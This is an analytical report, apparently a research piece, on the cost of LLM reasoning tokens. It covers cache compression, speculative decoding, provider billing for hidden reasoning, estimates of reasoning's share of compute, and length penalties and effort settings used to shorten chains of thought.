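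Compression shrinks the cache, which lowers *b* and makes room for more users. DeepSeek has compressed the cache the most. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a cache about 2% of the size of a common design's at a context of a million tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), layers share cache entries and store them at very low precision, which reduces the part that grows with the text to 890 bytes per token. A chain of 100,000 tokens adds 89 megabytes to this part of the cache, compared with 33 gigabytes for Llama. When the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the arithmetic for each new token rises by only a quarter.

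For a model like this, the cost of a chain is close to *aN*, so most of the length penalty in the worked example disappears. Full attention is still expensive at such lengths. Ho and colleagues estimate that in current models that use it, cache reads take up more than 94% of a decode step at a million tokens of context with large batches.

Other methods compress the chain of thought while the model is writing it. *AbridgeKV* (2026) trains the model to condense each finished block of text into the cache entries of a few special tokens, and the software then deletes the rest of the block's cache. The paper reports that if old entries are deleted without this kind of training, the model tends to write longer, often up to the limit. On 446 competition mathematics problems, keeping a quarter of the generated cache matched the accuracy and output length of a model trained in the same way with a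 full cache, and a fully loaded H100 finished problems 3.2 times as fast. People can still read the text, but the model continues from the condensed version.

*LongFlow* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 11.8 times the throughput after removing 80% of the cache, with little loss of accuracy. Such figures depend heavily on the baseline. Singh calculates that, with 128,000 tokens of context, shrinking Llama 3 70B's cache to an eighth of its size would speed up decode by only 25% for one user but almost fivefold for 32, because 32 users' caches make up most of what the chip reads.

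### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass of the large model. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in parallel, as it would a prompt. If the large model gives a guessed token probability *p* and the draft model gave it *q*, the software accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger. At the first rejection, it replaces the rejected token and discards the remaining guesses. The final text has exactly the same probabilities as it would without the draft model. One read of the weights and the cache yields several tokens, so both *a* and *b* fall.

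In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a method called DSpark raised the output rate of a 285-billion-parameter model to 2.67 to 3.77 times normal on mathematics and programming tests, compared with 1.80 to 1.93 times for an older method. The gain is smaller on a busy server, where checking the draft model's wrong guesses takes capacity away from other users. The method, introduced in *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), therefore checks fewer guesses when the load is high or the draft model's confidence is low. In DeepSeek's live service, V4-Flash users received their text 60% to 85% faster than with the previous method, while the servers' total output stayed the same. DeepSeek used the gain there to serve each user faster, so the cost per token did not fall.

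### What a latent step would save

A latent step skips sampling and the multiplication by a large matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

The matrix is a small part of a large model. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, so the matrix has about a billion entries, or 1.5% of the parameters. *CSV-Decode* (2025) gives the amount of computation as the vocabulary size times the hidden state size, so the share is larger in small models. When memory bandwidth is the limit, skipping the matrix may save nothing in a mixed batch, because the chip still has to read it if any other user is generating text. Sampling also takes little time. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) measured it at 2.2% of the running time for a three-billion-parameter model on consumer hardware.

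A latent step still requires the rest of the forward pass. In a system like Coconut, a continuous thought also takes up a position in the sequence, adding a KV entry that all later steps have to read. Replacing each token with one latent step would therefore save a few per cent at most.

Any large saving must come from taking fewer steps. Suppose 4,500 latent steps could replace the 30,000-token chain in the worked example, a step ratio of 0.15. With 14 users, the cost would fall from 7.7 cents to less than one cent. That is a reduction of 89%, slightly more than the 85% cut in steps, because the later steps would also have smaller caches to read. If the server used the freed memory to take on more users, the cost would fall by about 96%. With a cache as small as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, the saving would be close to 85%. But a readable chain of 4,500 tokens would cost nearly the same as the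 latent one, so latent reasoning is cheaper only to the extent that it needs fewer steps than the shortest text that works equally well.

Speculative decoding further reduces what latent reasoning can save. Its acceptance rule compares word probabilities, which a continuous thought doesn't have, so latent steps can't use it in its present form. If DSpark makes written text come out 2.67 times as fast and latent steps get no similar speedup, a latent method needs a step ratio below about 0.37 to save anything. In the example, a ratio of 0.15 would then save about 60% for a model whose inference cost is proportional to length, or about 43% at DSpark's best measured speedup of 3.77 times.

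## How reasoning tokens are priced and billed

The main AI companies charge the same rate for reasoning tokens as for answer tokens, even if the customer never sees the reasoning. On an average benchmark task in September 2026, output tokens, including reasoning, made up about 41% of the bill for GPT-6 Astra and about half of the bill for Claude Fable 5.1. The rest was for input, much of which the models had already processed in earlier turns.

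### Hidden text at the output rate

OpenAI doesn't show customers the reasoning tokens but bills them at the output-token price. A reply in the developer forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives the example of a model that uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer, so the customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens.

Anthropic offers a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, but charges for the full original. Its newest models return no reasoning text by default. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, this makes the answer start sooner but doesn't lower the cost. Some Claude models also write notes on their progress between tool calls. Customers can get a summary of each note, usually a sentence or two, but they pay for the full note.

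Google also returns only summaries of the reasoning but charges for the full text. Its price list for Gemini 3 Pro marks the output price as "including thinking tokens". DeepSeek has one price list for its models, whether they reason or not, and charges the number of tokens times the price. The consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) compared the four companies and found that all bill reasoning tokens as output. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, also bills them as output.

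Reasoning can make the response to even a trivial question cost several times as much as the answer alone. In a sample exchange from Cloudflare's *Inkling 256K*, the open model Inkling writes 29 words of reasoning before completing the phrase "The capital of France is" with a six-word sentence. The bill is for 52 output tokens.

### Usage reports and spending limits

With each reply, the provider sends a count of the tokens it will charge for. OpenAI gives the total number of output tokens and how many of them were used for reasoning. Google reports reasoning tokens in a separate field, which customers have to add to the answer tokens to get the billed total. Anthropic warns that its billed count won't match the number of tokens in the text a customer receives.

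Customers can set a maximum number of output tokens, which covers both reasoning and the answer. Anthropic enforces this limit strictly, unlike its effort setting. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the customer pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no answer. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends that new users reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. At GPT-6.2 Astra's current price, 25,000 output tokens cost a dollar.

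Google's older Gemini 2.5 models accept a budget for reasoning alone, but they may overshoot or undershoot it. Since 13 November 2026, Google Cloud has also charged for Gemini 4 replies of more than 32,000 tokens when the connection times out, as long as the customer can still retrieve the text.

OpenAI's "pro" mode makes a model do more work on a difficult problem before it answers. OpenAI bills all the tokens from this work at the model's normal rates, so the extra cost comes from the higher token count.

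### Current prices

The table gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens. They come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, and Google Cloud. The worked bill below uses the models in the last two rows.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
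| Gemini 4 Neon | $5.40 | $0.27 | $27.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 |

Google Cloud's list refers to promotional pricing, so the rates for Gemini 4 Neon may be temporary.

Cached input is text that the provider has already processed for an earlier request. If a new request begins with the same text, the provider can load the stored keys and values and skip most of the prefill work. On the newest models in the table, cached input is at least 95% cheaper than uncached input. But storing text in the cache costs extra. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to keep it for 30 minutes and 2.5 times to keep it for 12 hours. Anthropic charges 1.25 times for five minutes and 2 times for an hour.

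### Why output costs more than input

Every model in the table costs five times as much for output as for new input. The technical reason is that decode uses chips less efficiently than prefill, but the difference in efficiency may be smaller than five to one. In DeepSeek's service it was about 2.2 to one, and the company's prices have been close to that ratio. On a price list from before late July 2026, both of its models cost exactly twice as much for output. Cloudflare charges 2.5 times as much for Inkling's output as for its input.

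On OpenAI's September list, *Pricing*, output cost four times as much as input for GPT-4.1, eight times for GPT-5, six times for GPT-5.5 and five times for GPT-6 Astra. The technical cost of decode seems unlikely to have risen and fallen in this way. A ratio of exactly five at three companies with different models and chips also looks more like a convention than a measurement of cost.

Providers mostly charge a flat price per output token, although each token costs more to generate when more text precedes it. Anthropic bills a request of 900,000 tokens at the same rate per token as one of 9,000, so customers with short requests probably subsidize those with long ones. Other companies have passed on part of the extra cost. In September, OpenAI charged $75 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra with long contexts and $50 otherwise. Google's output price for Gemini 3 Pro was $18 per million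 tokens for prompts over 200,000 tokens and $12 for shorter ones.

Prices also depend on how quickly the customer wants the reply. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $20 if the customer submits requests in bulk and waits, $40 at normal speed, $80 in fast mode and $120 in the fastest mode. The $120 price will rise to $240 in March 2027. Part of this range reflects real costs, because faster generation requires smaller batches, but the planned increase probably reflects demand more than cost. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists cached input for DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.022 per million tokens off-peak and $0.044 at peak times, although the computation is the same at any hour.

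A list price is a poor guide to what a token costs the provider. Large customers negotiate discounts, and the price has to cover training, staff, idle chips and any profit. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost 20% less per output token than the models they followed. Outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from cheaper computation and how much from competition.

### The bill for an average benchmark task

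On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task at maximum effort and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The two models had the same score and the same output price, $50 per million tokens. The cost of their output is therefore:

GPT-6 Astra: 27,000 tokens × $50 per million = $1.35, or 41% of $3.26

Claude Fable 5.1: 78,000 tokens × $50 per million = $3.90, or 51% of $7.63

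These amounts include answers and tool calls as well as reasoning. Input accounts for the remaining $1.91 of Astra's bill and $3.73 of Fable's.

Dividing one average by the other makes sense only if both give each test the same weight. Artificial Analysis originally divided both totals by the same number of tasks. It now weights the token average and presumably weights costs the same way, but if it doesn't, these shares could be far off.

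Two pricing details could change these output costs. If Astra had produced all its output at the long-context price of $75, output would have cost $2.03, or 62% of the bill. That is an upper limit, because many of the tasks are short questions. Fable's output cost of $3.90 is slightly too high, because cheaper Opus models answer some of the requests. If those models wrote 4% of the tokens, as they did on version 4.1.1, and those tokens were billed at Opus 5's price of $25, output would have cost $3.82, or 50% of the bill.

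A rough token count shows how Astra's $1.91 input bill might divide between new and cached text. On version 5.0.1, the model processed 31 input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, 27,000 output tokens would go with about 840,000 input tokens. For these to cost $1.91, about 93,000 would have to be new text, at $12.50 per million to process and store, and the other 744,000 would come from the cache at $1 per million. The new text would then cost $1.17 and the cached text $0.74. Even at a tenth of the normal input price, rereading the record of the task would cost more than half as much as generating all the output.

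At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the same tokens would cost $2.31, and output's share of the bill would rise from 41% to 47%, because cached input is 60% cheaper for the newer model while new input and output are only 20% cheaper. Cheap caching may also be one reason output is a larger part of Fable's bill than of Astra's.

Output makes up a much larger share of the bill when a task involves less reading. In Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session, Claude Opus 5 processes 50,000 input tokens, 40,000 of them from the cache, and writes 15,000 tokens. Output then accounts for 84% of the token charges. For a single hard question, reasoning can be nearly the whole bill. To illustrate with round numbers, if GPT-6 Astra received a 500-token question, reasoned for 9,000 tokens and answered in 500, the total would be 48 cents, including 45 cents for reasoning.

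An agent is different because it has to read its instructions, files and tool results whether its reasoning is written out or latent. The comparison of Astra's runs with reasoning on and off suggested that reasoning made up 80% of its output. If so, reasoning cost about $1.08 per task, or a third of the bill. Even if latent reasoning were free, most of the other two-thirds would remain.

GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but only about 60% more per task, because it used fewer tokens. The effort setting has a larger effect than most price changes. At low effort, Astra cost $0.82 per task, a quarter of its cost at maximum effort. The widest differences are between companies. On version 4.1, in June, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $0.99, though GPT-5.5 scored 11 points higher.

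### When customers pay for old reasoning again

The $1.08 figure includes each reasoning token only once, when the model generates it. But an agent usually needs its earlier reasoning after a tool call, so the software sends that reasoning back with the next request. Anthropic requires customers to do this and charges for the resent reasoning as input.

Older Claude models drop their earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and its successors, and all the Fable models keep reasoning from the whole conversation, and Anthropic bills it as input unless the customer clears it. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 left out reasoning from earlier exchanges by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include it unless the customer asks them not to. Google sends customers an encrypted version of the reasoning, and they pay for more input tokens if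 they return it with the next request.

Each rereading costs little, but a long task has many. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 writes 1,000 reasoning tokens in the first of 60 turns. Writing them costs 4 cents. Storing them in the cache for the second turn costs 1 cent, with Anthropic's usual surcharge, and reading them in the remaining 58 turns costs 1.2 cents in total. These later charges add just over half to the original price. Reasoning from the last turn incurs no later charges. If the model writes the same amount of reasoning in every turn, the later charges add 39% on average.

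By the same calculation, storing and rereading Astra's reasoning would have cost about $0.49 per benchmark task if it reasoned evenly over 24 turns, its average on GDPval-AA v2, and the software kept all the reasoning. That would raise the total cost of reasoning from $1.08 to $1.57, or 48% of the bill. For Fable 5.1, with 60 turns and the same 80% share of reasoning (a guess for this model), the total would be $4.33, or 57% of the bill. Removing the written reasoning might therefore save between a third and somewhat more than half of an agent's bill, before adding the cost of whatever replaced it.

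These estimates assume that the cache works throughout. At Anthropic, changing the effort setting mid-conversation can invalidate the cache, and the customer then pays to process the whole history again. For a conversation of 500,000 tokens with Fable 5.2, reading from the cache costs 10 cents, while caching it again costs $5, as much as 125,000 output tokens. A customer who lowers the effort setting late in a long task could easily spend more on input than they save on reasoning. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now let customers of some models change the setting without losing the cache.

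## What share of inference goes to reasoning

Reasoning probably accounts for about a third of what AI companies spend on serving customers, and for about 13% of everything they spend on compute. Both figures are rough, because no company is known to publish either one. They come from multiplying three shares for which there is some evidence:

reasoning's share of serving cost = decode's share of serving cost × reasoning's share of output tokens

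reasoning's share of all compute = serving's share of compute × reasoning's share of serving cost

Serving means running models for customers, whether they pay or not. The rest of a company's compute goes to training, research and its own staff's use of the models. The first formula assumes that a reasoning token takes as much work to generate as any other output token. It leaves out the work of storing and rereading old reasoning in later turns, so its estimate may be somewhat too low for agents.

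### How much compute goes to serving customers

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's IPO filing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or at most 27% of that. Free access to Claude cost up to $640 million more, which brings serving to as much as 34%. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use.

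A year earlier, paying customers had accounted for up to 44% of Anthropic's compute bill. Their share fell because the total bill almost quadrupled while the cost of serving them grew only 2.3-fold. Revenue grew 14-fold, so the part left after serving costs rose from 12% to 85%. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports that this figure was minus 94% in 2024, when serving costs were almost two dollars for every dollar earned. Partner fees and marketing, which aren't compute costs, reduce the 85% to 66%.

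Serving may have taken so little partly because Anthropic was short of chips. The company told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. When that happens, it rents extra capacity short-term, usually at a higher price. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. About $5 billion of this went to short-term capacity. That spending pushed the company back into an operating loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic rented most of that capacity to keep up with customers, serving's share was higher than in the first half.

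Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts Anthropic's spending commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These commitments don't show how much of the new capacity will serve customers, because the company runs its chips as a single pool for every kind of work and doesn't disclose how it divides them.

Anthropic's books also omit some of the serving, because cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to Claude and run part of it on their own chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that including this serving would have added roughly 25% to Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025. If the same proportion held in 2026, counting it would raise serving's share from 34% to 47%.

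The figures for OpenAI are less complete. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites 2025 accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which OpenAI paid to Microsoft. Press reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute that year at $16 billion, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. None of these figures separates serving from research.

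Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent 60% of its 2025 revenue on inference. At that rate, OpenAI would have spent roughly $7.8 billion on inference, or 49% of its $16 billion in compute spending. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which by You's estimate adds about 25% to OpenAI's compute. Including that would raise the share to 59%. Both shares could be much too high or too low, because OpenAI charges different prices and supports far more free users.

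Smaller developers spend a smaller share of their compute budgets on serving. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $38 million on inference and $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025, so serving's share was 21%. At Z.ai, also Chinese, the share was 5% in the first half of that year, but the company had only $27 million in revenue. For the large companies that generate most of the world's reasoning tokens, reasonable low, middle and high values for serving's share are 20%, 40% and 60%.

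### What ordinary requests look like

Most published measurements of tokens come from benchmarks, which are harder than everyday work. In *State of AI*, the largest study of real traffic, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly in the 13 months to November 2025. They had no access to the text for this analysis, only to records of each request, such as which model the customer chose and how many tokens it read and wrote.

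At the start of 2025, reasoning models handled a negligible share of these tokens. By the end of the study they handled more than half. That share includes input as well as output, and most of the tokens were input, so reasoning itself made up much less than half of the total. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average output from about 150 to 400. By late 2025, output of every kind therefore made up only about 6% of the tokens in an average request.

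Much of the growth in input came from programming, which rose from about 11% of token volume in early 2025 to more than 50%. Programming requests often exceeded 20,000 input tokens because developers send the model their existing code. An agent also makes a separate request at each turn, which is one reason a task can involve tens of thousands of tokens at 400 tokens per request.

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. They are mainly developers who want to switch easily between models, and open models made up about a third of usage by late 2025. More than half of that open-model usage was roleplay, such as interactive fiction. The study excludes people who use an AI company's own chat app and businesses that buy directly from the company. It is also small for the industry, since Google processes about 100 trillion tokens a day.

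Chinese open models averaged 13% of OpenRouter's weekly volume in the study, and by June 2026 they had passed 50%, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. DeepSeek's models were processing three trillion tokens a day there, enough to match the study's total in just over a month. Because open models tend to write longer chains of thought than closed ones, reasoning may now make up a larger share of OpenRouter's traffic than of the industry's as a whole.

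### Decode's share of serving cost

In DeepSeek's figures from February 2025, output accounted for 57% of serving cost. This is the only such figure from a large working service. Nearly all of the output came from decode. Output's share of the cost depends heavily on how many users each server handles and how much input is new.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the time for each phase when a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. For *B* users at once, the times are approximately:

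prefill time = *B* milliseconds

decode time = 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds

Reading the model's weights once for each of the 1,000 output tokens takes 868 milliseconds, regardless of the number of users. With 100 users, prefill takes 100 milliseconds and decode takes 918, so decode is 90% of the total time. With 870 users, decode's share falls to 60%.

Speculative decoding lowers decode's share further. In Epoch AI's model it triples the speed of decode and leaves prefill unchanged, so with 870 users decode would take only a third of the time. But when Epoch AI fitted the model to measurements, it found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. Adjusting for that raises decode's share to about half, even before counting a fixed delay at each step.

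Servers can also run the two phases together, using the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle to process another customer's prompt. This makes it hard to divide the cost between the phases. If memory bandwidth is the limit, removing some decode work speeds up the whole server. If arithmetic is the limit, decode accounts for only about a third of the work in this example, so removing all of it would save no more than that.

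Caching, however, raises decode's share of the cost by reducing prefill. The average OpenRouter request has 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. At DeepSeek, 56% of input is cached, and an output token costs 2.2 times as much as a new input token. At those rates, decode would account for 25% of the cost of the average request if cached input were free. If 90% of the input were cached, as can happen in a long agentic task, decode would account for 59%.

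The evidence supports a range of about 25% to 85% for the share of inference that goes to reasoning. The low end applies to services that read a lot of new text and write little, and the high end to services with small batches or mostly cached input. A middle value of 55% is close to DeepSeek's actual figure.

### Reasoning's share of output tokens

In models where a comparison is possible, reasoning makes up roughly 80% to 95% of the output on benchmark tasks. The share in everyday use should be lower, because some requests go to models that don't reason and many others are too easy to need much reasoning.

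OpenRouter's figures allow a rough check. Average output grew from 150 to 400 tokens per request, and Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to reasoning. Reasoning made up about 62% of output in late 2025 if it accounted for all 250 added tokens, and about 31% if it accounted for only slightly more than half of them.

Since then, several leading models that always reason have appeared, which would raise the share. But customers can choose a lower effort setting, and agents now write a lot of code, which counts as output but not as reasoning. Both would lower the share. A low value of 30%, a middle value of 60% and a high value of 85% cover most of the plausible range.

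### Multiplying the shares

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving's share of compute | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Decode's share of serving cost | 25% | 55% | 85% |
| Reasoning's share of output tokens | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| **Reasoning's share of serving cost** | 7.5% | 33% | 72% |
| **Reasoning's share of all compute** | 1.5% | 13% | 43% |

The outer columns apply only if the shares are all low or all high. Changing one share at a time, with the others at their middle values, gives narrower ranges of 15% to 51% of serving cost and 6% to 20% of all compute.

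Reasoning's share of output and decode's share of cost tend to rise and fall together, because longer chains of thought increase both. A service that specializes in hard problems could therefore be near the high end for serving cost, and one that mostly summarizes documents near the low end.

The middle estimate implies that Anthropic spent about $1 billion on reasoning in the first half of 2026, out of total serving costs of up to $3 billion. The reasoning cost was about 6% of the company's revenue for the period. Customers paid far more than this for the reasoning tokens.

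### Why shares of tokens, money and compute differ

The same reasoning tokens can look trivial or very expensive depending on what they are compared with. Suppose a provider processes 100 million tokens: 80 million of cached input, 16 million of new input and 4 million of output, of which 3 million are reasoning. It charges GPT-6.2 Astra's standard prices, without the surcharge for storing text in the cache. Its computing costs are the same as DeepSeek's in early 2025, at $0.14 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, and we assume cached input costs nothing to process. Serving customers takes 40% of the provider's compute.

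| Compared with | Reasoning's share |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 3% |
| The customers' bill | 38% |
| Serving cost | 26% |
| The company's total compute | 10% |

Reasoning is only 3% of the tokens because agents process so much input, but it is 38% of the bill because output is priced at five times as much as new input and a hundred times as much as cached input. Its share of the serving cost is smaller because output is assumed to cost only about twice as much to compute as new input. The last figure is lower still because most of the company's chips aren't serving customers.

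Comparisons between companies can be even more misleading. In May 2026, DeepSeek's models handled 17% of the tokens on AI Gateway, a service that, like OpenRouter, gives developers access to many companies' models. But they accounted for only about 1% of customers' spending there, according to Host Hunters' *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume*, because DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 20 to 50 times less per token than comparable Anthropic models. A count that adds up tokens from both companies weights cheap and expensive tokens equally, so a rise in the share of reasoning tokens could come entirely from small models that use little compute.

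### Token volumes and the capacity to serve them

This is why we can learn little about the cost of reasoning from the token counts that companies publish. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens in April 2024 and about 90 trillion in December, according to Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think*. Tunguz's *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* quotes Google's later announcements of 480 trillion a month in May 2025 and more than 980 trillion in July. By May 2026, Google reported 1.2 billion tokens per second, or about 3,100 trillion a month.

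These totals almost certainly combine input and output. They also cover all of Google's services, including the summaries at the top of search results, which are probably short and come from cheap models. Microsoft's figure of 50 trillion tokens for one month in early 2025 covers only Foundry, its service for developers, so it isn't comparable with Google's.

The consultancy Exponential View estimates that the world's models process more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month, 14 times as many as a year before, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). An earlier Exponential View estimate, which Epoch AI quoted in May, was 40 quadrillion per quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month. Rapid growth could explain part of the difference, but such a large gap also suggests that these totals are very uncertain.

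According to the same report, total tokens grew 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026, while output tokens grew 30-fold. Output's share of all tokens therefore fell by 23%, probably because agents' input grew.

Reasoning's share did not necessarily fall too. Exponential View treats reasoning tokens as a cost of production, along with input, and Exame describes the 30-fold figure as growth in the output that reaches users. If the figure excludes hidden reasoning, reasoning could have grown faster than the total. Even if it includes reasoning, decode's share of the cost may have risen while output's share of the tokens fell, because the extra input was probably mostly cached text, which costs little to process.

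Some of the heaviest use is inside technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimates this at about a million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. If 60% of those were reasoning tokens, models would write 600,000 reasoning tokens per employee per day, about the length of several long novels.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also includes memory and the connections between chips, which have improved faster than arithmetic. Agents' work is largely decode with long contexts, which depends on those parts of the hardware. If the trend continues, decode will become cheaper relative to prefill, and reasoning's share of serving cost will fall unless models write more.

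They may well do so. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Jason Li estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the leading models, or billions on efficient open models. This is a limit on what the hardware could support, not a forecast of use. But as of May 2026, token volumes at Google and across the industry were growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as the capacity to serve a model of fixed size.

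### Reasoning that serves no customer

A model also writes a chain of thought for each attempt at a problem during reinforcement learning. This takes the same decode work as answering a customer. The training software then scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters. These steps take further computation, but the software can process all the tokens in a finished chain in parallel.

The cost per token may be lower than in serving, because nobody is waiting for the reply and the developer can use larger batches. But hard problems produce long chains, which limit the batch size.

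Companies count this work as research, so it doesn't appear in serving costs or in the 13% estimate above. Anthropic's $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use combines it with ordinary training on text, failed experiments and other work, and no public figure separates it out. That spending covers 66% of the company's compute. If a fifth of it went on generating chains of thought, this reasoning would take up another 13% of Anthropic's compute, as much as the middle estimate for reasoning done for customers.

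The models also generate reasoning for the companies' own staff. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That measurement is based on the prices customers pay for tokens, which overstates the compute involved. At Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026, a dollar's worth of tokens cost about 15 cents to serve.

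## Cutting the cost while keeping the reasoning readable

Developers can probably cut a typical chain of thought by half to two-thirds without lowering a model's scores or changing its architecture. They do this by rewarding shorter reasoning during training and by letting customers choose how much reasoning they want. This shortened chain of thought is the right baseline for judging what latent reasoning saves.

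### Length penalties

The rewards that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero ignored length. A length penalty reduces the reward for correct answers that took many tokens. Luc Feron and a co-author tested one in *side effects of length penalty in rl*, building on *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025):

reward = accuracy × (1 − *α* × *s*(*z*))

*z* = (length − mean length) ÷ standard deviation of length

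Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the mean and standard deviation cover only the correct attempts. The sigmoid function *s* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose three of the eight attempts are correct and take 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. With *α* at 0.4, their rewards are about 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69, and the five wrong attempts get zero. A long correct answer still gets a higher reward than a short wrong one. But a quick method that gets 0.91 when it succeeds, and succeeds nine times in ten, averages 0.82, which is more than the 0.69 from a slow method that always works. The penalty can therefore train a model to accept a small risk of error in exchange for a shorter answer.

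Feron's team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 2,400 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME did not noticeably drop with *α* at 0.4. The team made only one attempt per problem at each checkpoint, however, so they could have missed a small loss. They struggled to shorten the chains further without damaging the model's abilities.

The risk of shortcuts showed up on a different task. The team gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before the training, the model checked each word and was right 94% of the time. Afterwards it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had judged whole paragraphs at once. The drop is suggestive, but with 100 trials per version it could be partly due to chance. The model went back to checking each word when it was asked to work step by step.

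### Effort settings

A fixed penalty produces a model with one typical length. To make the length adjustable, a developer can vary the penalty during training and tell the model which one applies. Thinking Machines did this with its open model Inkling. In each training attempt, a system message stated an effort level, and the company adjusted the cost per token to match. In its simplest form, such a reward would be:

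reward = score − cost per token × number of tokens

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.00001 (both figures are invented). A chain of 20,000 tokens then loses 0.2, so writing it increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. With a penalty one-tenth as large, the threshold is 2 percentage points. The model learns a different balance between length and accuracy for each effort level.

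Customers set Inkling's effort to a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. "Low" means 0.3, and "high", the default, means 0.9. According to Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, a higher number doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response, and 0 discourages reasoning but doesn't rule it out.

Other companies use different methods for settings with similar names. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these methods. Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget on each problem, and counted the text of tool calls as well as the reasoning toward the budget. Alibaba's Qwen3 enforces its budget by interrupting the reasoning. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and then taught a single model to imitate them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses a token penalty that falls exponentially as the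 effort level rises. None of these methods guarantees that a higher setting will do at least as well as a lower one on a given task.

### Recent savings

Inkling matches Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a third of the tokens. Raschka calls this a useful result but notes that Inkling's score comes from its developer's own test software, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

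Kimi K3 writes much less than its predecessors on easy tasks. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) measured a median of 55 reasoning tokens for it on six coding tasks, compared with 351 and 195 for two models of the previous generation. Kimi K3 completed every run and had the lowest cost per success of the three, even though its tokens cost 2.5 to 3.3 times as much. But it is one of the wordier models at maximum effort on the harder tasks in the Artificial Analysis index.

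At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per coding task as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 62 to Sol's 55 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index. But it cost about 15% more per task because its price per token was 2.5 times as high.

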